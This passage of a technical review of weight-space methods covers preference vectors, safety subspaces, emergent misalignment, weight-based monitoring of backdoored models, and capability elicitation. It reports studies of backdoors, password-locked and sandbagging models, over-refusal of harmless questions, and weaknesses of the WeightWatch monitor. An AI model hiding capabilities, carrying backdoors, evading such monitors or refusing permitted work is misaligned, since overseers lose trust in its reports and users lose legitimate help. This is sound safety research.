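| DPO, safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors produced the most helpful model, but it was somewhat less harmless than the models trained with reinforcement learning, which refused about twice as many harmless questions. Human raters saw a similar trade-off. They preferred the preference-vector model in 77.5% of pairwise comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness, while Reward Soup won 58.6% on harmlessness.

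A high harmlessness score can be misleading because a model can get one by refusing every question. With vectors built using PPO, the 8B model's harmlessness score from the automatic preference model rose from 3.25 to 5.93, but the 8B model refused 69.8% of harmless questions.

They also added vectors for honesty and for supportive psychological counselling to Llama-3.2-3B. A separate preference model scores each trait, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

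| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same plus counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score was higher than the starting model's, but each vector also affected other traits. The counselling vector lowered honesty below its starting value, and the honesty vector made the model considerably more helpful.

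### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* whether any set of directions in weight space is specific to safety. A developer who knew such a set could fine-tune a chat model on new data, remove the part of the update that damages safety and keep the rest.

The candidate directions came from two weight differences: a released chat model minus its base model, and the base model trained on safe answers minus the original base model. The difference for each matrix was split into singular vectors, and the strongest output directions were kept, in amounts from 1% to 99% of the total. The controls were a random selection of the same singular vectors and the strongest directions of a random matrix.

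Next, they fine-tuned the chat and safety-trained models on maths problems, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful examples. They split each update ΔW into UUᵀΔW, the part whose output lies along the candidate directions (the columns of U), and the rest, ΔW − UUᵀΔW. They added one part or the other to the model, then measured accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini score answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

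Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the candidate subspaces than maths updates. For both, the share of the squared norm inside a subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for the controls. But the part of an update inside a candidate subspace raised accuracy (for maths updates) or harmfulness (for harmful updates) more than a random part of the same size did. Deleting this part from the mixed updates reduced both effects. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update has a large effect along these directions, and that a filter based on them reduces usefulness in proportion to how much it improves safety.

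The size of the difference from the controls varies. The table shows two of the five models after fine-tuning on the mixture.

| Part of the update kept | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Strongest half of the directions | 65% | 1.69 | 75% | 1.60 |
| Random half of the same directions | 64% | 1.62 | 76% | 1.46 |
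| Half the directions of a random matrix | 64% | 1.57 | 75% | 1.48 |
| Strongest 99% of the directions | 69% | 1.83 | 78% | 1.67 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 | 81% | 1.96 |

The one-point differences in accuracy are within sampling error, so these two models give little evidence that the strongest directions help with maths. Harmfulness rose more in the strongest half, which if anything hints that the directions are slightly specific to harm. But small differences in this table may be unreliable. Keeping 99% of the directions left the 7B model at 1.67, far below the 1.96 of the full update, although the two updates should be almost identical.

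### Overlap in weights and activations

The candidate subspaces might have been the wrong ones, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other, using the same overlap measure as Hu and colleagues, which is based on squared cosines. If safety had its own subspace, the update that made the model safe should overlap most with the update that made it harmful, since both change safety. But the pair that overlapped most was the maths and harmful updates in the chat models, and the maths and safety updates in the models with separate safety training. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would.

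This test compares only output directions. Suppose a harmful update adds (1, 0) to the output when the prompt mentions weapons, and a maths update adds (1, 0) when the prompt contains an equation. Their output directions are identical, so the overlap is 1. But if their input directions are perpendicular, their task vectors are too, and a prompt can trigger one update without the other. Squaring the cosines also discards the sign, which determines whether a preference vector makes a model more or less harmless. The results are good evidence against filters based on output directions alone, but they don't conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that a signed vector over all the weights can change harmlessness.

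The researchers ran a similar test on activations. They gave the models 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, recorded the activations at the last generated token, and compared the strongest directions for each set. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the maths prompts.

This is evidence against a separate region of activation space for harmful prompts, but a direction that separates them from other prompts could still exist. For example, two sets of activations could vary widely in the first two dimensions, while the third is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for the others. The two strongest directions would be the same for both sets, so their overlap would be 1, but the third dimension would separate the sets perfectly.

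### Why a direction can work without being specific

To a first approximation, a step δ in the weights changes a behaviour's score by δ·g, where g is the gradient of that score. The step is usable for a trait if its dot product with that trait's gradient is well away from zero. To be specific to that trait, it must also have a dot product near zero with the gradient of every other behaviour that matters. Specificity is much harder to achieve because a model has a great many behaviours.

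Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for harmlessness and (−0.6, 0.8) for helpfulness. The step (1, 0) raises harmlessness by 1 and lowers helpfulness by 0.6. The step (0.8, 0.6) raises harmlessness by 0.8 and leaves helpfulness unchanged. The second step is specific to harmlessness, but training for harmlessness alone would favour the first because it raises harmlessness faster. Ponkshe and colleagues tested directions that training had produced, so a specific direction could exist that none of their methods would find.

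Some directions have large dot products with many gradients, and Ponkshe and colleagues believe this is true of their directions. Such a direction amplifies maths ability in an update trained on maths data and harmfulness in one trained on harmful data, so its effect on safety depends on the training data.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that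 the effect did not appear with secure code, or with the same insecure code presented as educational material. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice, and found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

A rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce misaligned behaviour. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of different ranks on the insecure code, using Qwen2.5-32B. For each rank, they sampled 800 answers to the eight questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

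| LoRA rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

In repeated runs at rank 32, the average was 3.4%, about 3.3 percentage points more than after training on secure code (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3). Full fine-tuning on the insecure code gave 0.3%, which was not clearly different from its own control. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this low rate, because the researchers varied the learning rate fivefold and the training length threefold, and the rate among coherent prose answers never exceeded 1.6%.

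Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a malicious persona that the model can already represent, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a separate solution. But the rank-1 model was also less coherent, so part of the trend may come from a higher effective learning rate at low rank. The pattern also isn't general to LoRA, since the misalignment rate in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on bad medical advice gave 22% misaligned answers, compared with 1% after good advice.

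The evidence from the weights partly supports the persona explanation. Drake and Eberstadt estimated a persona direction from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adapters trained on insecure code wrote along this direction 3.7 times as strongly as random updates of the same size. The ratio was 1.7 for adapters trained on secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code. But Drake and Eberstadt derived the direction from misaligned LoRA models, so its match with the insecure-code adapters is less surprising.

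Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting a persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and Nadaf used the main directions of the differences in activations as the subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout a narrow fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so even this intervention was not specific to broad misalignment.

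Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left the share of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. This is probably because an update can change activations along other directions, and later layers can turn those changes into movement along the persona directions.

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from a persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice increased misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%. Training may have compensated by shifting the weights towards the persona, a shift that would have remained after the steering stopped.

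A narrow update may affect unrelated questions because it shifts the model's activations in a similar way on both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts that fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. This fits with the adapters that Wang, Engels and colleagues studied, which added almost the same direction to every token. An adapter that acts like a steering vector cannot limit its effect to code or medicine. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others.

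Emergent misalignment is also more fragile than the headline rates suggest. In Nadaf's own runs on code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, so the original control failed at this scale. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment from risky financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Training on just 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the researchers could misalign the model again once they matched the lengths.

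Rao and colleagues also tracked how the adapter's direction rotated during training, which earlier work had linked to a sudden onset of misalignment. They saw a spike in the rotation around step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour. The models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but when tested with openly harmful requests, they were not clearly more willing to help.

### Monitoring with weight differences

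A direction doesn't have to be specific to be useful as a warning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model to detect behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, without any of the training data. Their method, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix from the fine-tuned ones.
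2. Split each difference into singular vectors and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. While the model handles ordinary traffic, compute the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values so far.
4. Flag any input that produces a value outside the recorded range, then extend the range to include it.

The false alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. If the latest of n ordinary inputs is no different from the others, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be lower because one unusual input may set records on many directions at once.

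Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger, and models whose developers had trained them to forget a subject. For the second group, the monitor had to flag questions about that subject. They measured false alarms on ordinary chats and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Detected | False alarms, chats | False alarms, MMLU |
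|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| Backdoor from LoRA, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Backdoor from full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Backdoor from reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Trained to forget hazardous knowledge | 36.2% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
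| Trained to block harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The researchers claim a detection rate of 93% to 100% for backdoors, but this excludes the adapter with multiple triggers. They attribute its lower rate to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats, and report a much better result with other words. More generally, the monitor flags what is unusual compared with past traffic, so it can miss a trained behaviour that users set off regularly from the start.

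When triggers are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches every trigger but has a 0.5% false alarm rate raises about 50 false alarms for every real one. Still, WeightWatch did far better than BEAT, an existing detector that doesn't look inside the model. On five backdoored models trained with reinforcement learning, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% at a false alarm rate below 2%.

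Developers can also use the directions to audit a model by reading the conversations that produce the most extreme values. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions had automatic descriptions that mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen used emoji in half of 50 suitable test answers, more than the other two models did. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its directions had a description that mentioned politics. An audit that finds nothing about a subject is therefore weak evidence that the training data didn't include it.

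### Identifying the training objective

Paul tried to infer from the weights alone what an adapter had been trained to do. For each of 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, he measured the size of the update to each matrix, how evenly its strength was spread over the singular values, and the cosines between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. He then gave these measurements to a linear classifier. It relied most on the cosines, whose coefficients were about ten times those of the measures of spread and 30 times those of size.

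Paul reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random adapter of one kind higher than a random adapter of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 1.00 when separating healthy adapters from altered ones, with no errors on 11 test adapters. Only about three of those were healthy, so the true false alarm rate could still be high. Paul trained most of the altered adapters with DPO on reversed preferences and built the others from steering directions. The healthy adapters all came from ordinary supervised training, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the method instead of the harmful objective.

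The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness is more convincing because both used DPO with the same settings. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate the two kinds perfectly one time in ten. The adapters for each objective also shared a random seed and differed mainly in how long they were trained, so the test adapters probably resembled those used to train the classifier.

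The classifier's score shows that an adapter differs from healthy ones, but it is a poor measure of how harmful the adapter is. Adapters trained on reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters, and compliance rose with longer training. Adapters trained on reversed helpfulness complied with only 15.3%, although the classifier was just as confident that they had drifted.

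Paul also trained a classifier on healthy and DPO adapters alone. It failed on the steering adapters, giving every one a lower drift score than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). Paul interprets this as evidence that DPO and steering change the weights in opposite ways. But the steering adapters produced only incoherent text, so they are a poor test of how the classifier would handle working adapters from another training method. Paul recommends calibrating a monitor separately for each method, which requires examples from all of them. WeightWatch needs no such examples, but it can raise an alarm only when the behaviour appears in use.

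## Whether an adapter teaches a capability or brings out one the model had

Training can raise a model's score on a task whether or not the model could already do it. Researchers call it elicitation when training brings out a capability the model already had, and teaching when it adds one the model lacked. The amplification factor can't show which has happened, because it describes a single matrix. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the difference matters for safety, because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous capability in a model but not to teach it.

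Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, propose that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to demonstrate it. The prompt must not supply the capability. For example, a prompt for translating French words can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may be hard to find. It is also rather narrow, because training on one example might bring out a capability that no prompt does.

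### How much a small update can hold

An adapter with p trained numbers, each stored in b bits, has at most 2^(pb) possible settings, so it can hold at most pb bits of information. For example, a rank-1 update to a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix has 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 163,840 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. The full matrix has 26 million numbers and takes up about 52 megabytes.

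A random eight-digit phone number contains log₂(10⁸), or about 26.6 bits, which gives a sense of scale:

| What is trained | Numbers | Most it can hold at 16 bits each | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 7B adapter in the maths tests by Morris and colleagues | 13 | 208 bits | 7 |
| Rank-1 update to one 5,120-by-5,120 matrix | 10,240 | 163,840 bits | about 6,200 |
| Rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 48 million bits | about 1.8 million |

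These are upper limits. At 2 bits per weight, the practical estimate Thinking Machines used, the update in the second row could hold only about 770 phone numbers.

The argument for elicitation starts from this bound. Suppose training 13 numbers, which hold 208 bits in total, turns a model that fails at school maths into one that succeeds. The base model and the adapter's design determine all 2²⁰⁸ possible results before training begins, and training only selects one of them. Solving the problems takes arithmetic, English and some common sense, which is more than anyone could write down in 208 bits, so nearly all of that knowledge must come from the base model.

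Low rank alone is much weaker evidence that the model already had the capability. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has room for more than 200,000 phone numbers. So the success of Ward and colleagues' rank-1 reasoning adapter doesn't show that the base model could already reason that well.

### What the bound leaves open

Choosing one of a million procedures that a model has already stored takes only about 20 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain how a single training example can be enough to select one. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely procedures, and only one of them answers "yes" to a certain question. If the correct label is "yes", it identifies that procedure and so provides 10 bits, even though a yes-or-no label can provide at most one bit on average. The label will be "yes" in only one of 1,024 cases, so the average here is about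 0.01 bits. The paper states that even the average can exceed the label's own entropy, which is mathematically impossible. A full written solution has many tokens, so it can easily provide 20 bits.

However, a procedure that takes few bits to describe may still be new to the model. Suppose a model can carry out 16 simple operations, such as reversing a list or doubling a number. These can be combined into 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, ten-step procedures, so specifying one takes 40 bits. It would be odd to claim that the model already had all of them. The bound shows that the operations came from the base model, but their combination could have come from training.

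The size of an update is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find, so a capability that takes few bits to elicit may still take a lot of computation. A 128-bit encryption key is shorter than the 13-number adapter, which is 208 bits, yet nobody can find one by guessing. Morris and colleagues went through the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K three times and sampled four answers to each problem each time, so one run used 90,000 answers. They repeated the training with seven learning rates and three random seeds.

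An adapter can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. A strict marking program may reject a correct answer because it is in the wrong place, and a small update may be enough to correct the placement. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs for GSM8K, so that only its style has to change. One possible change is longer answers, which are known to help with maths. In their experiments, larger adapters tended to produce both longer answers and higher rewards.

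One of their baselines, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model specialised in maths, scored 65.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K before training, barely more than its 63.6% on the much harder MATH500. The GSM8K score may have been low because of how the model presented its answers. Training 392 numbers raised the scores to 86.0% on GSM8K and 74.8% on MATH500.

### Training very few numbers

TinyLoRA, the adapter from the same paper, can shrink to a single trained number shared by all the matrices. The update is then this number times a fixed change, which depends on a random draw and on the singular vectors of the frozen matrices, so training can only move the model back and forth along one straight line in weight space. Even so, training raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 4 points. The line was chosen partly at random and without any maths data, so it can hardly contain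 much mathematics. The gain, whether from better reasoning or better presentation, must therefore depend almost entirely on the base model.

As with intrinsic dimension, larger models needed fewer trained parameters. The table gives the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that small adapters achieved, averaged over six maths tests, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Smallest adapter | Medium adapter | Larger adapter |
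|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29% (16) | 80% (252) | 88% (504) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% (13) | 87% (196) | 95% (392) |

This trend would be hard to explain if the adapter itself contained the skill. The shares are approximate, because Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from earlier work.

The model family also mattered. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, compared with 74% for a Qwen model of the same size. Llama generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to perform equally well. This fits the suspicion that Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems, but differences in architecture could also contribute.

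Very small updates can also work without TinyLoRA's choice of directions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The same pattern held across several domains and model families, so it isn't limited to Qwen or to maths.

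### Abilities hidden on purpose

With ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which capabilities were there before fine-tuning. So in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid capabilities in models with about 7 billion weights. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models without the password to see how much of the hidden performance came back.

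A single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the performance on programming and competition maths, but MMLU, the multiple-choice test, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that full solutions are more informative and harder to memorise than multiple-choice answers, which contain at most 2 bits each when there are four options. Demonstrations from one group of problems also usually restored performance on the others, even when the groups had different passwords.

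The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, giving the model a mark for each answer but no demonstrations. This worked when the locked model's weak answers were right often enough. It worked much less well on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at such problems, and it did not work at all when the locked model produced random tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to bring out a capability that a model has.

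Fine-tuning may hide a capability only superficially, which would make these models unusually easy to unlock. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and were locked afterwards, while others had the password rule in their training data from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but still only a small number.

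Later experiments used models whose hidden capabilities were harder to bring out. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) introduced a new way to train models to hide capabilities. On a programming task, only fine-tuning, not prompting, restored the hidden capability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to underperform and another try to detect them. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform.

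These experiments show that restoring a capability can take very little data when the model is known to have it. To show that every gain from a small amount of data is elicitation, researchers would also have to give the same demonstrations to models known to lack the capability and find no improvement.

### Random changes near the pre-trained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, improved models without computing any gradients. Their method, RandOpt, typically makes several thousand copies of a model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores each copy on a small set of training problems and keeps the best, usually 50. These copies then vote on the answer to each new problem.

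The noise contains nothing about the task, so all the information comes from the selection. Choosing one changed model out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits, and choosing 50 takes about 400 bits. Each change alters billions of weights, so counting them can greatly overstate how much the training added.

With 2,000 random changes, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored 70% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Three conventional methods scored about 79% when the researchers let the resulting models vote too. Random changes worked only if the base model was already good enough. They didn't help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights and helped a Qwen model with 0.5 billion only slightly, but gains rose quickly from about 1.5 billion weights. On untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

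Gan and Isola conclude that a large pre-trained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and this specialisation increased with model size. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. After pre-training on several kinds of curve, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, random changes made the network continue a line in many of these ways, sometimes correctly. Without pre-training, random changes of the same size had almost no effect on its predictions.

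A theorem from Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko offers a different explanation. If a model's score changes roughly linearly with its weights, the best of N random changes should improve it by about

σ‖a‖√(2 ln N)

where σ is the typical change per weight and a is the gradient of the score. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A random change is almost perpendicular to a in a large model, but it is also very long, and the two effects cancel. Going from 100 guesses to 10,000 multiplies the expected gain by only 1.4. Random search can therefore work wherever the score has a slope, even if there are no ready-made specialists nearby.

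The theorem probably doesn't explain the whole thicket. Gan and Isola measured the density of improvements with a σ of 0.005, which is 50 times the scale at which Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found roughly linear behaviour in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Gan and Isola found few improvements around a model of that size. Larger models may stay linear over longer steps, in which case the slope could account for part of the effect.

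Gan and Isola also tested how much of the gain came from format. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 86.7% with RandOpt. Of this, 19.0 percentage points were problems the base model had solved but presented in the wrong format, and 12.3 points were problems it had got wrong. The model also lost 0.7 points on problems it had got right before. These figures imply that the base model scored about 56%, but another table in the paper lists it at 79.8%, presumably because the prompts or marking differed. With that baseline, the total gain would be only about 7 points.

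Some of the 12.3 points may also come from the voting, because a model that answers correctly most of the time can do better by answering repeatedly and taking the majority. Gan and Isola leave open whether random search can reach dramatically new skills. In their experiments, the gains levelled off as they used more guesses and larger models.

### New facts and new languages

If someone invents a person and a phone number after a model is pretrained, no prompt can bring that number out of the model. A model that can give the number after fine-tuning must have learned it from the fine-tuning data, and the adapter must have enough capacity to store it.

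Learning a new language poses the same problem on a larger scale. Matching 5,000 unfamiliar words to 5,000 known meanings, with no pattern to help, takes log₂(5,000!), or about 54,000 bits, not counting grammar. The 13-number adapter couldn't hold a hundredth of that. At 2 bits per number, a rank-1 update to one 5,120-by-5,120 matrix probably couldn't hold it either, but a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of an 8-billion-weight model would have plenty of room. Real languages usually take less information to learn, since they share words and grammar with languages the model already knows.

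Teaching a capability also tends to take more examples than bringing one out, because learning one arbitrary word doesn't help the model learn the next. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. If each training example shows one of 100 unrelated facts at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. By contrast, one demonstration was often enough to bring out a hidden ability.

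They propose a measure, excess description length, for how much useful information a model absorbs from its training data. For n training examples, it is

(sum of the losses on each example just before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

The loss, measured in bits, is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Suppose two models start by guessing yes-or-no answers, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. If the first improves after 10 examples and the second after 1,000, the excess loss is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits for the first and 900 bits for the second. The first model needed a hundredth of the information to improve by the same amount, which suggests elicitation.

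On its own, this would be close to defining elicitation as learning that takes few bits. Donoway and colleagues preview a more convincing experiment from a companion paper. Teaching models a related skill first, such as multiplication written with ordinary symbols, reduced the information needed to learn the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026), which uses the same measure, also reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance.

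In the companion results, small adapters used for elicitation fell behind full fine-tuning once they had absorbed about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter, while those used for teaching fell behind only above 1 bit. The lower threshold can't be a simple storage limit, since adapters can absorb far more per parameter when they learn something new. Donoway and colleagues do not identify the cause. Because the thresholds differ, developers can't use one figure for bits per parameter to predict when an adapter will be too small.

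Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA fell well behind full fine-tuning in continued pre-training on code and mathematics. For ordinary LoRA training, this is the closest evidence against the view that adapters in general bring out capabilities the model already had. If the training only selected existing skills, a rank-256 adapter should have had more than enough capacity, unless it was hard to optimise.

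### Telling the cases apart

The easiest check is to ask the base model the same question many times. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training then makes the model succeed every time, the training has made an existing ability reliable. The answers must be hard to guess, though, since 100 random answers to a four-option question will almost certainly include the right one. Researchers should also try several prompts and accept correct answers in any format, so that they don't mistake a formatting problem for a missing skill.

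If the base model never succeeds, the result is less informative, because a password-locked model can fail every time without the password and still have the capability. The check is more useful for reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, because the training has nothing to reinforce until the model gets some answers right. But a model might still learn on easy problems first and later solve harder ones that it could not solve at the start.

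Researchers can also train an adapter of the same size on a weaker base model. If the adapter supplies most of the capability, the weaker model should improve by a similar amount. In the TinyLoRA and random search experiments, small or weak models improved much less, so the gain depends on the base model. But the weaker model may have lacked the basic operations rather than the finished skill. The multiplication experiment is a cleaner comparison because it uses the same model with and without the relevant knowledge.

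If a model can recall facts invented after its pre-training, the adapter must have taught them. Researchers can assign random codes to made-up people, train the adapter on these pairs, and ask the model for the codes in new wording. By increasing the number of people until the model starts to fail, they can measure how much new information an adapter of a given size holds in practice. If an adapter improves maths but can store only a few codes, it can't have improved maths by storing many new facts.

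The model could still have learned a short new procedure. Researchers could test this by drawing ten-step procedures at random from the trillion possible sequences of 16 operations, and checking that the base model can carry out each operation but not the whole sequence, even with many attempts and different prompts. If training 13 numbers were then enough for the model to apply the sequence to new inputs, very small updates could teach capabilities as well as elicit them.

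## Whether the site of an edit is where the capability is stored

Even if a base model had a capability before fine-tuning, a successful edit doesn't show where in the model it was. An edited site, such as a layer or a weight matrix, can be the subject of four different claims:

1. Changing the site is enough to change the behaviour.
2. The model needs the site for the behaviour.
3. The site holds the information behind the behaviour.
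4. The site holds nothing else.

Suppose a network outputs w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, so it multiplies its input by 5. Editing either weight can change this behaviour, since doubling either one makes the network multiply by 10. The behaviour also depends on both weights, since setting either to zero destroys it. But only w₂ holds the number 5. Copying w₂ into another network with weights (1, 1) makes that network multiply by 5 too, while copying w₁ changes nothing. If the first network also uses w₂ for another task, then w₂ is not specific to this behaviour. A model can also store a capability in a place it doesn't depend on. If it has two copies of a fact, for example, removing one may make no difference.

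Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the site is enough | Edit only that site and measure the behaviour | Other sites may work equally well |
| The model needs the site | Disable it, and disable random sites of the same size as a control | The site may only pass information on |
| The site holds the information | Read the information from its activations, or copy them into a run that lacks it | Earlier layers may have supplied the information |
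| The site holds nothing else | Disable it and measure many other behaviours | An untested behaviour may depend on it |

Training an adapter or adding a task vector tests only the first claim.

### The experimenter chooses where an adapter acts

An adapter can change only the matrices a developer attaches it to. If it is attached to the query and value matrices, the whole learned change will be in those matrices, wherever the model stored the capability.

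Hu and colleagues compared several choices of attention matrix in GPT-3, with a fixed budget of about 18 million trained parameters, which allowed a rank of 4 when adapting two kinds of matrix and 2 when adapting all four. On WikiSQL, adapting the query and key matrices scored 71.4, and adapting the query and value matrices scored 73.7. Adapting all four also scored 73.7, so success with queries and values doesn't rule out the other sites. The experiment couldn't test the MLP blocks because the researchers froze them. Thinking Machines later got better results by adapting those blocks.

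The lower score from adapting the query and key matrices shows that the choice of site matters. But these matrices determine only which tokens the model attends to, so an adapter on them can't directly change what the model copies from those tokens. That may explain the lower score, wherever GPT-3 stored its knowledge of database queries.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe a case in which the evidence for one site looked almost perfect. They used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention blocks), and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using the head's activations. Adding steering vectors at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made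 the model more truthful while keeping its answers informative. Steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

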